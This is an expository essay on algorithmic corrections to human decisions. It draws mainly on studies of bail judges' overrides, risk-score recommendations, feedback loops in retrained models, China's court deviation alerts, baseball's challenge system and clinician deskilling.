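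The choice of training data can matter as much. Chicago's investigators began upholding more complaints in 2017, probably because of body cameras and a reform of the complaints agency. Stoddard and colleagues trained one model on the years before the change and another on the years after it, then used both to flag officers from 2017. Among officers flagged only by the newer model, 22.1% went on to commit misconduct, compared with 6% of those flagged only by the older model and 2.9% of all officers. A department that had kept the older model would have sent help to the 6% group and overlooked the 22.1% group.

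## Choosing a correction and testing whether it helps

Suppose a court has good evidence that its judges jail too many low-risk defendants and release too many high-risk ones. It could show the judges their own records, warn them during a hearing, recommend a decision, limit their freedom to depart from it, or let the model decide. Each option gives the model more influence than the one before, and more influence helps only where the model does better than the judge.

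### The case for correction

Cass Sunstein has argued for using algorithms in this way in several articles and in *Noise*, the 2021 book he wrote with Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony. He starts from the premise that judges' mistakes follow a pattern. His main example, from the New York bail study, is what he calls current offence bias. Judges treated high-risk defendants as low-risk if the current charge was minor, and low-risk defendants as high-risk if the charge was serious.

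The next premise is that a formula can avoid such mistakes, because it has no noise and, if it learns from outcomes, need not copy the judges' bias. Sunstein adds that a formula makes trade-offs explicit, because its designers have to decide how many missed court dates they will accept to keep one more person out of jail. A judge can make that trade-off differently in every case without telling anyone. If this is right, a court could jail fewer people with no more missed court dates, and keeping the old system would harm people needlessly.

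The premise about patterns is well supported in New York, at least for the riskiest and safest defendants. Whether the premise about bias is true depends on which outcome the formula predicts, as with the hospital software that predicted costs instead of illness. But even if every premise is true, the conclusion doesn't follow unless judges use the formula well. Judges often reject what an algorithm recommends, so a court has to find out how good judges' decisions are when they have the formula.

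### Showing judges their own records

The mildest option is private feedback. For example, a judge might learn that she jails 12% of defendants in the lowest risk band, while her colleagues jail 6%. This costs little, and she still makes every decision herself. Feedback is more likely to help with bias than with noise, because a judge who learns only that she is inconsistent doesn't know which way to adjust.

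The best-known evidence comes from the National Basketball Association, where Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers found that referees called relatively more fouls against players of another race than against players of their own. Newspapers reported the finding widely in May 2007. Price and Wolfers, working with Devin Pope, later examined games played after their original data ended and found that the bias had continued until the publicity and then disappeared. They concluded that the referees had most likely changed how they made decisions once they knew about the bias.

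That result is encouraging, but every referee had heard the news, so there was no comparison group. Something else that changed in 2007 could explain the result. The national press had also exposed the referees, and a confidential note to a judge may well have less effect.

Public pressure can also change decisions without improving them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. They returned to their usual rate shortly afterwards, and defendants' behaviour on release changed little.

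### Warning before a likely error

A judge can easily forget a note about last year's cases during a busy shift, so a court might prefer a warning that appears during the case. It could use a deviation alert, an automatic warning that a decision differs from what a model predicts for similar cases, as some Chinese courts do for sentences. Or it could warn the judge that she is in a situation where people tend to go wrong, such as after a run of similar decisions, without suggesting what the right decision is.

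In 2022 Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues modelled anchoring in college admissions, by which they meant the influence of a reader's own recent decisions on the next one. Their model used the sequence of decisions to identify the ones that anchoring had probably affected. Correcting those decisions afterwards produced 2% more agreement with the decisions they treated as right. They also tried to prevent anchoring by changing the order in which people saw the items, which raised agreement by 7% in an online experiment.

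Reordering files has an advantage over a warning because it doesn't depend on anyone reading or believing a message. But a bail court has to see defendants soon after their arrest, so it can't keep some waiting for a better place in the queue.

These warnings would also be unnecessary most of the time. In the asylum courts, the previous case changed fewer than 2% of decisions, so a judge who received a warning after every grant would soon learn to ignore it. If the court warned her only when the model's confidence was very high, it would miss most of the errors.

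### Recommending a decision

A recommendation gives the judge a prediction based on the records and leaves her free to consider what they lack. Courts tested this approach long before machine learning. In 1981 John Goldkamp and Michael Gottfredson began an experiment in Philadelphia with 16 judges and 1,920 bail cases. Eight judges, chosen at random, received guidelines that suggested a decision based on the seriousness of the charge and the defendant's risk. They could depart from the guidelines if they gave a reason. The other eight decided cases as before. The guidelines made decisions in similar cases more consistent, but missed court dates and rearrests hardly changed.

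The guidelines drew on the court's own past practice, so they were similar to the predicted judge in New York. The New York results suggest that the guidelines should have helped somewhat, but the guidelines experiment had so few cases that it could easily have missed a small improvement.

Kosuke Imai and colleagues later ran a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used checklist that scores defendants on their risk of missing court or committing a new crime. Their first analysis covered 1,891 cases. The judge saw the scores in about half of them, chosen effectively at random. The scores made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards, but they may have led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores.

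In 2025 Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues analyzed the trial further and found that the recommendations had not made decisions about cash bail measurably more accurate. The checklist alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for more people who would have stayed out of trouble. That depends partly on where its designers set the threshold, since a checklist can rank defendants well and still recommend bail too often.

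Recommendations can have much larger effects. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received a recommendation in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks this is because a judge who releases a defendant on official advice is partly protected from blame if the defendant goes on to commit a crime.

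*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* describes decision-makers who treat a recommendation as the default. If a high-risk score comes with advice to detain, a judge may hesitate to overrule it even if it hasn't changed her own estimate of the risk. The score at which the advice switches from release to detention is therefore a policy choice, and a court shouldn't leave it to the software supplier.

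### What judges do with the power to override

An override, a decision that departs from the model's recommendation, may reflect information that the judge has and the model lacks. It may also reintroduce the errors that the model was meant to remove. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) measured which was more common in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020.

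The city's algorithm is a simple points system based on facts such as the defendant's age, criminal record and current charges. It recommended detention in about 16% of cases, and 54% of those defendants went free anyway. Of the defendants it recommended releasing, 12% stayed in jail.

A judge may override the algorithm only because she is more lenient than its designers, so her overrides alone don't show how skilled she is. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 85 of 100 defendants, and 17% of those released commit misconduct, which here means missing court or getting arrested again. If releasing the 85 with the lowest risk scores would have led to a misconduct rate of 14%, her overrides raised the rate by 3 percentage points.

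The 14% is hard to estimate because she jailed some of those 85 people. The researchers used the method Arnold and colleagues had used to estimate average risk in New York, extending the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%, but they applied it separately to the defendants below each score. At the lower scores, some judges release nearly everyone, so the researchers didn't have to extend the trend far.

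In a 2025 study in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Angelova and colleagues found that the judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10%, around six people, did better. The researchers estimate that following the algorithm at the same release rates would have prevented about 300 incidents a year.

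The study also reports that 69% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random, but this claim is much weaker. It relies on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released, compared with 15.9% of those who were released. For both figures to be right, only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct, so the judges would have been jailing people much safer than those they released. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, so the true figure could easily be above 15.9%. When the researchers counted only release without money bail, the share of judges who did worse than chance fell to 8%, so the judges may have been bad at guessing who could pay bail.

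The estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm was more stable, ranging from 85% to 98% in the main alternative calculations. It still depends on the trend. Without any assumption about how jailed defendants would have behaved, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

### What the better judges did differently

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and records. Angelova and colleagues then modeled the judges' decisions, as Kleinberg and colleagues had done in New York, to separate the judges' predictable habits from everything else.

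| Difference in misconduct compared with the algorithm (points) | All judges | Better judges | Worse judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | +2.4 | −1.5 | +3.5 |
| From predictable use of the recorded facts | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| From departures that the recorded facts don't predict | +2.1 | −1.9 | +3.1 |

Both groups used the recorded facts slightly less well than the algorithm did. The departures in the last row presumably reflect private information, and they reduced misconduct for the better judges but raised it for the worse ones. Some of this contrast was inevitable because the researchers had sorted the judges by their results.

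Other evidence supports the same conclusion, however. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the worse judges lowered their release rate by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, although the later defendants had nothing to do with that case. The better judges did not react. Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and hardly changed for white ones. There was no detectable drop in misconduct.

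*Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (NBER, 2024) describes a survey in which the worse judges seemed to put more weight on demographic factors, including race. The better judges paid more attention to things the algorithm ignored, such as drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The better judges also tended to have a smaller gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who would have behaved alike, so the worse judges were not trading accuracy for fairness.

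The reaction to violent cases matters for feedback too. A judge who hears about every released defendant who commits a violent crime, but never about those who return to court, may make worse decisions. Feedback should give her the rates of both outcomes instead of memorable cases.

### Limiting overrides

If most overrides do harm, a court can restrict them. Angelova and colleagues cite a hiring study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overrode an algorithm's recommendations ended up with worse employees. But they also cite a study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova of a child maltreatment hotline, where staff were more likely to override a score when the system had calculated it wrongly, so a ban on overrides would have left those errors uncorrected.

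To let only the good judges override, the court would have to know who they are. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree didn't predict which judges were good. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, but that is too weak a basis for deciding what an individual judge may do.

A judge's own record is a better guide. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge who did 1 point worse than another in the first half tended to do about 0.64 points worse in the second, with a margin of error from roughly 0.1 to 1.2. There were only about 600 cases per judge, so a court that granted the right to override on this evidence would make many mistakes.

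Limiting overrides in only one direction may be easier. The extra detentions after a violent case were mainly of people the algorithm had recommended releasing. A court could require a second judge's agreement before a judge detains someone against a recommendation to release, but leave judges free to release people against a recommendation to detain. This would prevent some of the worst reactions with few drawbacks, though it wouldn't stop judges from releasing the wrong people.

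### Replacing the judge

Full replacement removes the good overrides along with the bad ones. Rambachan simulated it for the New York judges who had failed his test for systematic prediction mistakes. He measured the result as a weighted average of the share of released defendants who miss court and the share of all defendants in jail, and tried different weights.

Suppose a judge jails 30% of defendants, and 15% of those she releases miss court. The equally weighted average of these two rates is 22.5%, and lower is better. A 20% improvement would lower it to 18%.

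When the algorithm took over only the decisions where judges had made detectable mistakes, among the riskiest and safest defendants, the results were never worse than the judges' and were up to 20% better. When it took over every decision, the results depended on the weights and could be up to 25% worse than the judges'.

These are worst-case figures. When the algorithm releases someone the judge jailed, the calculation assumes the highest risk the evidence allows, while the judges' own results need no such assumption. The 25% is therefore a possible loss, not a forecast. The judges may have useful private information about medium-risk defendants that full automation would discard, and the New York data can't rule this out. Angelova and colleagues are more optimistic about automation largely because they extrapolate from a trend, whereas Rambachan assumes the worst case.

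A court that wanted to try partial replacement could start by automatically releasing defendants in the lowest risk band. A mistaken release might lead to a missed court date or a new offence, but it wouldn't put anyone in jail.

### Baseball's challenge system

In the 2026 season, Major League Baseball began letting players challenge umpires' ball and strike calls. It could have replaced the umpires' judgement of these pitches altogether, since cameras can track every pitch and minor leagues had used the technology since 2021. But players strongly preferred to keep the umpire and have a right to challenge him, and MLB (2025) gave this as a key reason for choosing the challenge system.

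The umpire calls each pitch as before. If the batter, pitcher or catcher disagrees, he taps his hat or helmet at once, without help from his team, and the camera system determines the call. This takes about 15 seconds. Each team starts the game with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails, which discourages players from challenging every call.

The Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026) reports that players made 10,557 challenges in the first regular season and won 5,686 of them. Catchers succeeded 59% of the time, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. The Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason* (2026) reports that batters had a higher success rate in the playoffs than in the regular season, and that teams challenged more often.

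Players challenged only the calls they doubted, so the 54% success rate isn't the umpires' overall error rate. The system corrected about 2.3 calls a game. An umpire judges well over a hundred pitches in a game, so one who was right 95% of the time would still make more than five mistakes. Most errors probably still stand, and the sport has accepted that in return for correcting some of the important ones.

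Players won 46.5% of challenges at the most critical moments, compared with 53.3% overall, according to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, which covers games up to June. This isn't necessarily poor judgement, since a challenge with a lower chance of success is worth making when the game depends on it.

Teams also differed in how well they used their challenges. The Associated Press cites estimates that Cincinnati gained 16.8 runs from challenges over the season and Cleveland lost 13.4. If courts gave defendants a limited right to challenge bail rulings, it would probably benefit those whose lawyers knew when to use it. Courts also have no camera to settle a challenge. A risk score that conflicts with a judge's ruling is only an estimate, so a successful challenge should lead to a second hearing instead of an automatic reversal.

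### Tools in use without a public evaluation

Baseball tested its system for years and publishes detailed results, which most justice systems do not do. Sargeant (2026) identified 45 AI tools in use or development in or around the UK justice system in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, a review for the Nuffield Foundation. Only seven had a public evaluation, one had an evaluation in progress, and 37 had none. Of the 27 tools already in live use, 22 had none.

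No study in the review looked at what happened to the people whose cases an AI tool had helped to process. Many of these tools transcribe hearings, search documents or schedule cases, so this gap is less worrying than it would be for a bail score. Sargeant also points out that official guidance treats human oversight as the main safeguard, yet no evaluation of a tool in use in the UK examined whether it works. The override study gives good reason to check that it does. A randomised trial of one of the tools, a chatbot that gives housing advice, is due to report in spring 2027.

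### Designing a fair trial

To find out whether a correction helps, a court has to introduce it in some randomly chosen places and not in others. It can randomise cases, as Dane County did. But then the same judge decides some cases with the score and others without it, and what she learns from the scores may change how she decides the other cases. If so, the trial would understate the effect.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025), which uses the Dane County trial as its main example, argues that the design of an experiment can change how judges respond. A judge who sees a score in one case out of ten might study it closely, while one who sees it in nine out of ten might follow it out of habit. A trial should therefore show scores about as often as the court would in normal use.

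Randomising judges, as in Philadelphia, keeps the two groups apart but requires more cases. Suppose 15% of all defendants miss court and a correction would cut this to 13%. A trial that randomises cases needs about 4,700 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Philadelphia had 960 in each group, which would be enough only if the rate fell to about 11%.

Even that is too generous, because 120 cases from one judge provide less information than 120 cases from 120 judges. If differences between judges accounted for 1% of the variation in whether defendants miss court, the 960 cases would provide only as much information as about 440 independent ones. The Philadelphia and Dane County results therefore can't rule out a modest benefit from recommendations.

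The trial should count missed court dates among all defendants, including those in jail, and report the jailing rate alongside. If it counted only released defendants, a change in whom judges release could look like a change in defendants' behaviour. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, so nobody has to guess what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The correction has helped if jailing and missed court dates both fall. If one falls and the other rises, whether it has helped depends on how the court weighs them, which the court should write down before the trial begins.

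The test should also compare the correction with simpler alternatives. A warning might help only because it makes the judge stop and read the file again. If so, a reminder on randomly chosen cases would work as well. One group of judges could receive such reminders, and another could use a checklist that weights every item equally. If the model's warnings don't help more than either alternative, the court has no reason to buy the model.

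A short trial may also make the correction look more effective than it is. Kentucky passed a law in 2011 that required judges to consider risk scores when setting bail, and Megan Stevenson found that the early changes in their decisions faded as they returned to their old habits. A trial should run for at least a year or two, and an outside team should watch for harm to any group of defendants and have the authority to stop the trial. The court should publish the plan before the first case and publish the results whatever they are.

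## What goes wrong when the correction runs automatically

A correction that passes a two-year trial can still go wrong later if a court keeps running it on every case and periodically retrains the model. The model then begins to influence the records it learns from and the judges who are meant to check it. Much of the evidence about judges comes from China because its courts have built some of the most ambitious systems of this kind.

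### Errors that hide themselves

Suppose a model estimates a 40% risk of missing court for a group of defendants when the true figure is 20%, and the court automatically detains everyone above 30%. Because nobody in the group is released, the court never learns how many would have returned, and there are no new outcomes from the group to correct the estimate in the next version of the model.

The opposite mistake tends to correct itself. If the model put the risk at 20% when it was really 40%, the court would release these people, more of them than predicted would miss court, and retraining would raise the estimate. As a court keeps retraining its model, the errors that remain will therefore tend to be the ones that jail people.

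*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) simulated a system that approves or refuses applicants and learns only from those it approves. Its starting data contained no successful applicants from a group that made up 15% of the population. The system refused everyone in that group in every round, despite retraining. Its AUC was 0.811 on the data it had collected but only 0.660 on a fair sample of everyone. A system that started with representative data scored lower on its own collected data (0.795) but higher on the fair sample (0.756), so comparing the systems only on the data they collected would have favored the worse one.

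In another of their simulations, a temporary change to the approval rule in the first round shut the group out permanently. People can also remove themselves from the data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes non-native speakers who give up on a speech recogniser that misunderstands them, which leaves its developers with even less non-native speech to train it on.

Since accuracy figures can hide the error, a court should count the outcomes it observes for each type of defendant. If police arrested hundreds of defendants of one type last year and the court released almost none of them, nobody is measuring that group's risk. *Beyond Ads* (2021) suggests a similar warning sign for pollution inspections: inspectors keep visiting one plant while a worse polluter goes unvisited. Noticing this requires another source of information about the unvisited plant.

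The most direct fix is to release a small random share of the people the model would detain. Suppose the group has 1,000 cases a year and the court releases 5% of them by lottery. If the true risk is 20%, about 10 of those 50 people will miss court. If the model's 40% estimate were right, a result that low would happen only about twice in 1,000 times, so the court would soon know that the estimate was wrong. It would need about two years to be fairly sure that the risk was also below its 30% threshold.

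The lottery would lead to about 10 more missed court dates a year. Meanwhile, the court would jail about 760 people a year who would have come back.

The odds in the lottery shouldn't depend on the model's score. If defendants with higher scores had a smaller chance of release, the worst overestimates would take the longest to discover. For the same reason, *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026), which discusses AI systems where a fast model decides which proposed actions go ahead, recommends checking rejected actions at a fixed rate.

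Chien and colleagues warn that random approval may be unethical. Someone who gets a loan by lottery and can't repay it ends up with worse credit. In bail, the lottery mostly helps the people it releases, and the danger falls on others. If a released defendant hurt somebody, the victim would have a serious complaint against the court, and so would a defendant who stayed in jail only because he lost the draw.

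On the other hand, the rota already assigns defendants to strict or lenient judges more or less by chance. In New York, the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants at a rate more than 20 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth. A 5% lottery would add little to this randomness, and it would eventually get many people out of jail.

The objection is much stronger for violent charges, which the court could leave out of the lottery. The court could also limit the lottery to people not far above the threshold. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes this kind of limit to reduce the risk of such experiments. A lottery for everyone scored between 30% and 45% would find the error in the example, but it would miss a worse error that gave the same group a score of 60%.

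Another remedy Chien and colleagues studied is to tell people what they could change to get approved. This works best when the change would actually lower their risk. It may suit lending better than court decisions, since a defendant can't undo a missed court date.

### Deviation alerts in China's courts

When judges release people a model recommends detaining, the outcomes can also reveal the model's errors. Automatic correction discourages judges from disagreeing with the model, including those who make good use of information the model lacks. China's courts are the main example, because some of their software issues warnings about judges who depart from the usual result.

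Chinese judges once needed their superiors' approval before giving judgment. According to The Diplomat's *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?*, the Supreme People's Court ended this practice because it exposed judges to interference, but then worried that unsupervised judges would be inconsistent. It therefore adopted a policy of similar judgments for similar cases, which it hoped to achieve with AI.

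Inconsistent sentencing was a real concern. Chinese law allows three to ten years in prison for rape, for example, so two lawful sentences can be seven years apart. In an article summarised by China Justice Observer, two judges of the Supreme People's Court cited public complaints about different judgments in similar cases. But neither the complaints nor the wide legal range shows how much of the variation is unjustified. Song (2021) notes in *Sentencing Disparity in China* that equal treatment is only one of the values that conflict in sentencing. Two thieves who took the same amount may deserve different sentences if one of them has paid the victim back.

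Since 2020, judges in China have had to search for similar past cases before deciding certain cases, including those with no clear legal rule and those under supervision by court leaders. China Justice Observer's *SPC Further Regulates Similar Case Retrieval System* reports that the Supreme People's Court widened the requirement in November 2021. Published judgments often don't mention the search results, even when a party has raised a similar case, so it is hard to tell how often a search changes a ruling.

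Deviation alerts put more direct pressure on judges. The high court of Jiangsu province has a platform that predicts a sentence from the case file and compares it with the judge's. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025), the platform issues a warning when the two differ by more than a fixed amount. The Diplomat describes systems that send these warnings to the judge's superiors, who can then begin supervising the judge.

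In *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems*, Papagianneas (2021) describes a platform in Yibin, Sichuan province, that flags certain kinds of cases to higher courts. It can also freeze a case after an irregular step until the court's president lets it continue. The high court in Jiangxi province built its system to reduce judges' workload, but the system also records every decision in a case for possible use in supervision. Papagianneas concludes that both systems increased control over judges, although their designers had nearly opposite intentions.

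Luo, in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, uses fieldwork and court documents to argue that alerts discourage independent reasoning. Judges have to justify a deviation to court leaders before they can proceed. Luo also reports that judges start from the recommended outcome and then look for precedents to support it. In one court in Jiangsu, judges called a system that drafts their rulings "multiple-choice justice".

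Automatic alerts give judges a reason to conform. Suppose the software predicts 36 months and issues an alert for any sentence more than 20% away from that. A judge who thinks 24 months is right has to explain herself to her superiors if she imposes it, but she can give 29 months without explaining anything. If many judges do this, sentences will cluster just inside the threshold, as speeding tickets in Florida clustered just below the speed at which the fine jumps. A court could check its own records for this pattern.

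Luo doesn't say how many sentences the alerts have changed, and some of the judges who gave way may have been wrong. But an alert can be wrong too. The Diplomat's article reports that some judges complained that the cases the software suggested weren't similar enough to be useful. A warning based on such cases would be little help in judging whether a sentence was fair.

Official claims about how widely courts use the technology go beyond the evidence. In *China’s court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, the journalist Stephen Chen reports the Supreme People's Court's claim that AI plays a role in every verdict. Papagianneas, Luo and the Oxford institute describe patchier use.

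| Subject | What the Supreme People's Court announced | What other accounts describe |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The system connects to every working judge's desk | Some courts have much better systems than others, and there is no standard design |
| Timetable | AI in every court by the end of 2025, and high-level support for judges by 2030 | In 2025 it was still unclear whether all courts would get the national AI platform |
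| Deviation alerts | Guidance from 2022 encourages them | Some courts use them, including in Jiangsu |
| Drafting | AI should help judges write documents | Some courts use drafting software, but systems that write whole judgments are still experimental |
| Judge's role | AI must never decide in place of the judge | Judges may have to justify departures to court leaders |

Conformity would also make the model harder to check. If alerts made strict and lenient judges release the same people, researchers could no longer use contraction or Rambachan's test, because both depend on judges disagreeing. It is therefore a warning sign if judges on the same shifts start to decide more alike but missed court dates don't fall.

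A court can protect useful disagreement by recording the judge's decision before she sees the software's. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026) recommends that judges form their own opinion first. The court could also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where the judge agreed with the software, so that she can't count on avoiding an explanation by agreeing. If many judges give the same reason for disagreeing with the software, such as a hospital stay, the court should add that information to the database.

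### Corrected decisions as training data

Wu and Lin studied Shanghai's "206" system, which recommends sentences to prosecutors based on past verdicts. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with the system's help and 65.6% of those made without it. The system may have helped prosecutors work out what judges would accept, or they may have used it more often in simple cases. Either way, the figures measure how often judges agreed with prosecutors, so they don't show that the sentences became fairer.

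Judges can agree with a model much more often without becoming more accurate. Suppose a model and a court's judges disagree in 30 of every 100 cases. The court then starts showing judges the model's recommendations, and they switch to the model's choice in 20 of those 30 cases. Agreement rises from 70% to 90%. But if the model was right in 10 of those 20 cases and the judges' original decisions were right in the other 10, the number of mistakes stays the same.

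If the court then retrains a decision model on these rulings, the new model will learn the old one's mistakes as if they were the judges' own opinions. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) warns that models trained on their own output could become more confident in their errors. It also reports that experts given a model's suggestions corrected its errors but took less initiative. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) shows that retraining on data partly labelled by earlier versions can make a model both more accurate and more biased, so better accuracy doesn't rule out this problem.

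Outcome models have a related problem, because decisions can change the outcomes. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example about a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A hospital doesn't offer this treatment to patients whose chance of survival is below 10%. A model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so they don't get the treatment. They die, and the next version of the model gives such patients a 0% chance of survival.

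A model can also do harm while its accuracy improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that treats all its patients with end-stage cancer with radiotherapy. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital starts treating only those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it. The table illustrates this with made-up numbers for 100 patients in each group.

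| | Treating everyone | Following the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours: alive after six months | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing tumours: alive after six months | 50 | 30 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The new policy causes 20 more deaths within six months, but the model's AUC rises because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the AUC can't fall in a simple setting like this one, where the hospital used to treat everyone and the treatment helps both groups. They also prove that a model whose predictions are well calibrated both before and after it is introduced is useless for making decisions, because it can't have changed anyone's outcome.

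A successful intervention can also mislead the analyst. Suppose a court texts reminders to defendants whom a model rates as high risk for missing court, and the reminders work. These defendants now return to court, so the retrained model rates them as low risk. The court stops sending them reminders, and they start missing court again. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that updates can remove useful signals from successful medical tools in this way.

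The problem has already come up in Scotland, where family doctors could see the third version of a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions while researchers were building the fourth. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that the doctors may have acted on the old scores and so changed the data available for the new model.

The best defence is for the court to keep a random group of cases, perhaps one in ten, in which nobody sees the model's output, and to use them to train and test the next version. If judges agree with the model much more often when they can see its output, but defendants' outcomes are no better, the extra agreement isn't helping. For hospitals, Balcarcel and colleagues suggest trials that randomise whole units, and models that predict what would happen to a patient with and without a given treatment.

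### Shared errors

When many judges rely on one model, they share its mistakes. Suppose each judge would wrongly jail 10% of low-risk defendants, and the judges' errors are independent. If a second judge reviews every case, both judges will be wrong about only 1% of low-risk defendants. If both judges follow a model that is wrong about 10% of low-risk defendants, the second review won't free any of the people wrongly jailed.

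The number of errors at the first hearing is the same, but they fall on different people. A low-risk defendant who is unlucky one year with independent judges will probably be luckier the next time, but with a shared model he may lose every time because of something in his record. Ludwig and Mullainathan remark that some algorithms have seemed, at best, "consistent" in their mistakes.

Different judges can also err in the same direction at the same time. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a finding that judges in Louisiana gave sentences about 6% longer after their state university's football team lost unexpectedly. But that effect depends on the team's results, while a fault in a model can last until someone finds it.

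In China, the technology company iFlyTek developed the 206 system with Shanghai's high court. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports that courts and prosecutors in many other places, including Anhui, Guizhou and Henan, have adopted similar iFlyTek systems. If these systems share a faulty rule, they could repeat the same mistake across much of the country, though the institute doesn't document this happening. The fragmentation that Papagianneas describes gives some protection, because courts with different suppliers are less likely to share a fault. China's official report on court technology treats uneven development as a shortcoming and calls for more coordination, which could reduce that protection.

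When people all use the same model, their agreement is also weaker evidence that they are right. Judges who share a model can agree and still be wrong, like the doctors who all used the same grades for knee X-rays.

One warning sign is that the same type of case starts going wrong in many courts at once. A very low rate of successful appeals is harder to interpret, since it could mean that the decisions are good or that the appeal judges are using the same model. A court could make appeals a real check by having appeal judges decide without seeing the model's output. It could also run a second model, built by another team on different records, and review the cases where the two models disagree.

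### Inherited bias and loss of skill

People can adopt a model's errors even when they make the final decision. Wu and Lin found that once prosecutors had seen a recommended sentence, they had trouble departing from it, even when the facts might have justified a different one. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) reports an experiment in which clinicians tended to follow a model's estimates before being told anything about how it was trained or tested.

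The effect doesn't always show up in overall accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, ran an online experiment with 290 people. Some used a tool that recommended an answer, and others used one designed to help them test hypotheses. Both groups performed equally well, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to decide, which changed the kinds of errors they made. Experts were as susceptible as novices.

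In bail decisions, for instance, a judge who wrongly jails 10 of every 100 defendants and wrongly releases another 10 is right 80% of the time. If a tool leads her to wrongly jail 15 and wrongly release 5, she is still right 80% of the time, but 50% more people are jailed by mistake. A court should therefore monitor the two kinds of error separately, using the random releases to estimate how many people are wrongly jailed.

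Telling people how biased a model might be may help them make fairer decisions. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people without legal training to make parole decisions. The researchers matched each criminal history across Black and white, male and female prisoners, so any difference in treatment came from the participants. Each person made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI might be. People showed less ethnic and sex bias when they had the recommendation and chart than when they decided alone.

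However, showing the chart was only marginally better than showing the recommendations without it. The researchers had also balanced the recommendations and generated the bias figures at random, so the experiment doesn't show that people can correct the bias of a real model. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) cites a study that found people pick up less of an AI's bias when they are warned that the AI can be wrong.

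Most of the direct evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, where software highlights possible growths on a screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that measured the loss directly, in 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the procedures they still did without AI. The review notes that the study wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or the time of year could explain some of the drop.

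A newer trial in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
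| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors did better with AI. Their rate afterwards still looks higher than at the start, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and other factors. Experienced doctors' rate hardly changed, though the margin of error allows for a fall of about 5 percentage points, close to the 6-point drop in the Polish study. So the trial makes a large loss of skill less likely without contradicting the Polish study.

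AI may even improve training. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had learned with detection software later did better on their own, though the study covered only six doctors. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti and Donahue, 2025) shows in a theoretical model that a tool can teach people which facts matter by drawing attention to the most informative ones, though decisions may be less accurate until people learn how to use those facts.

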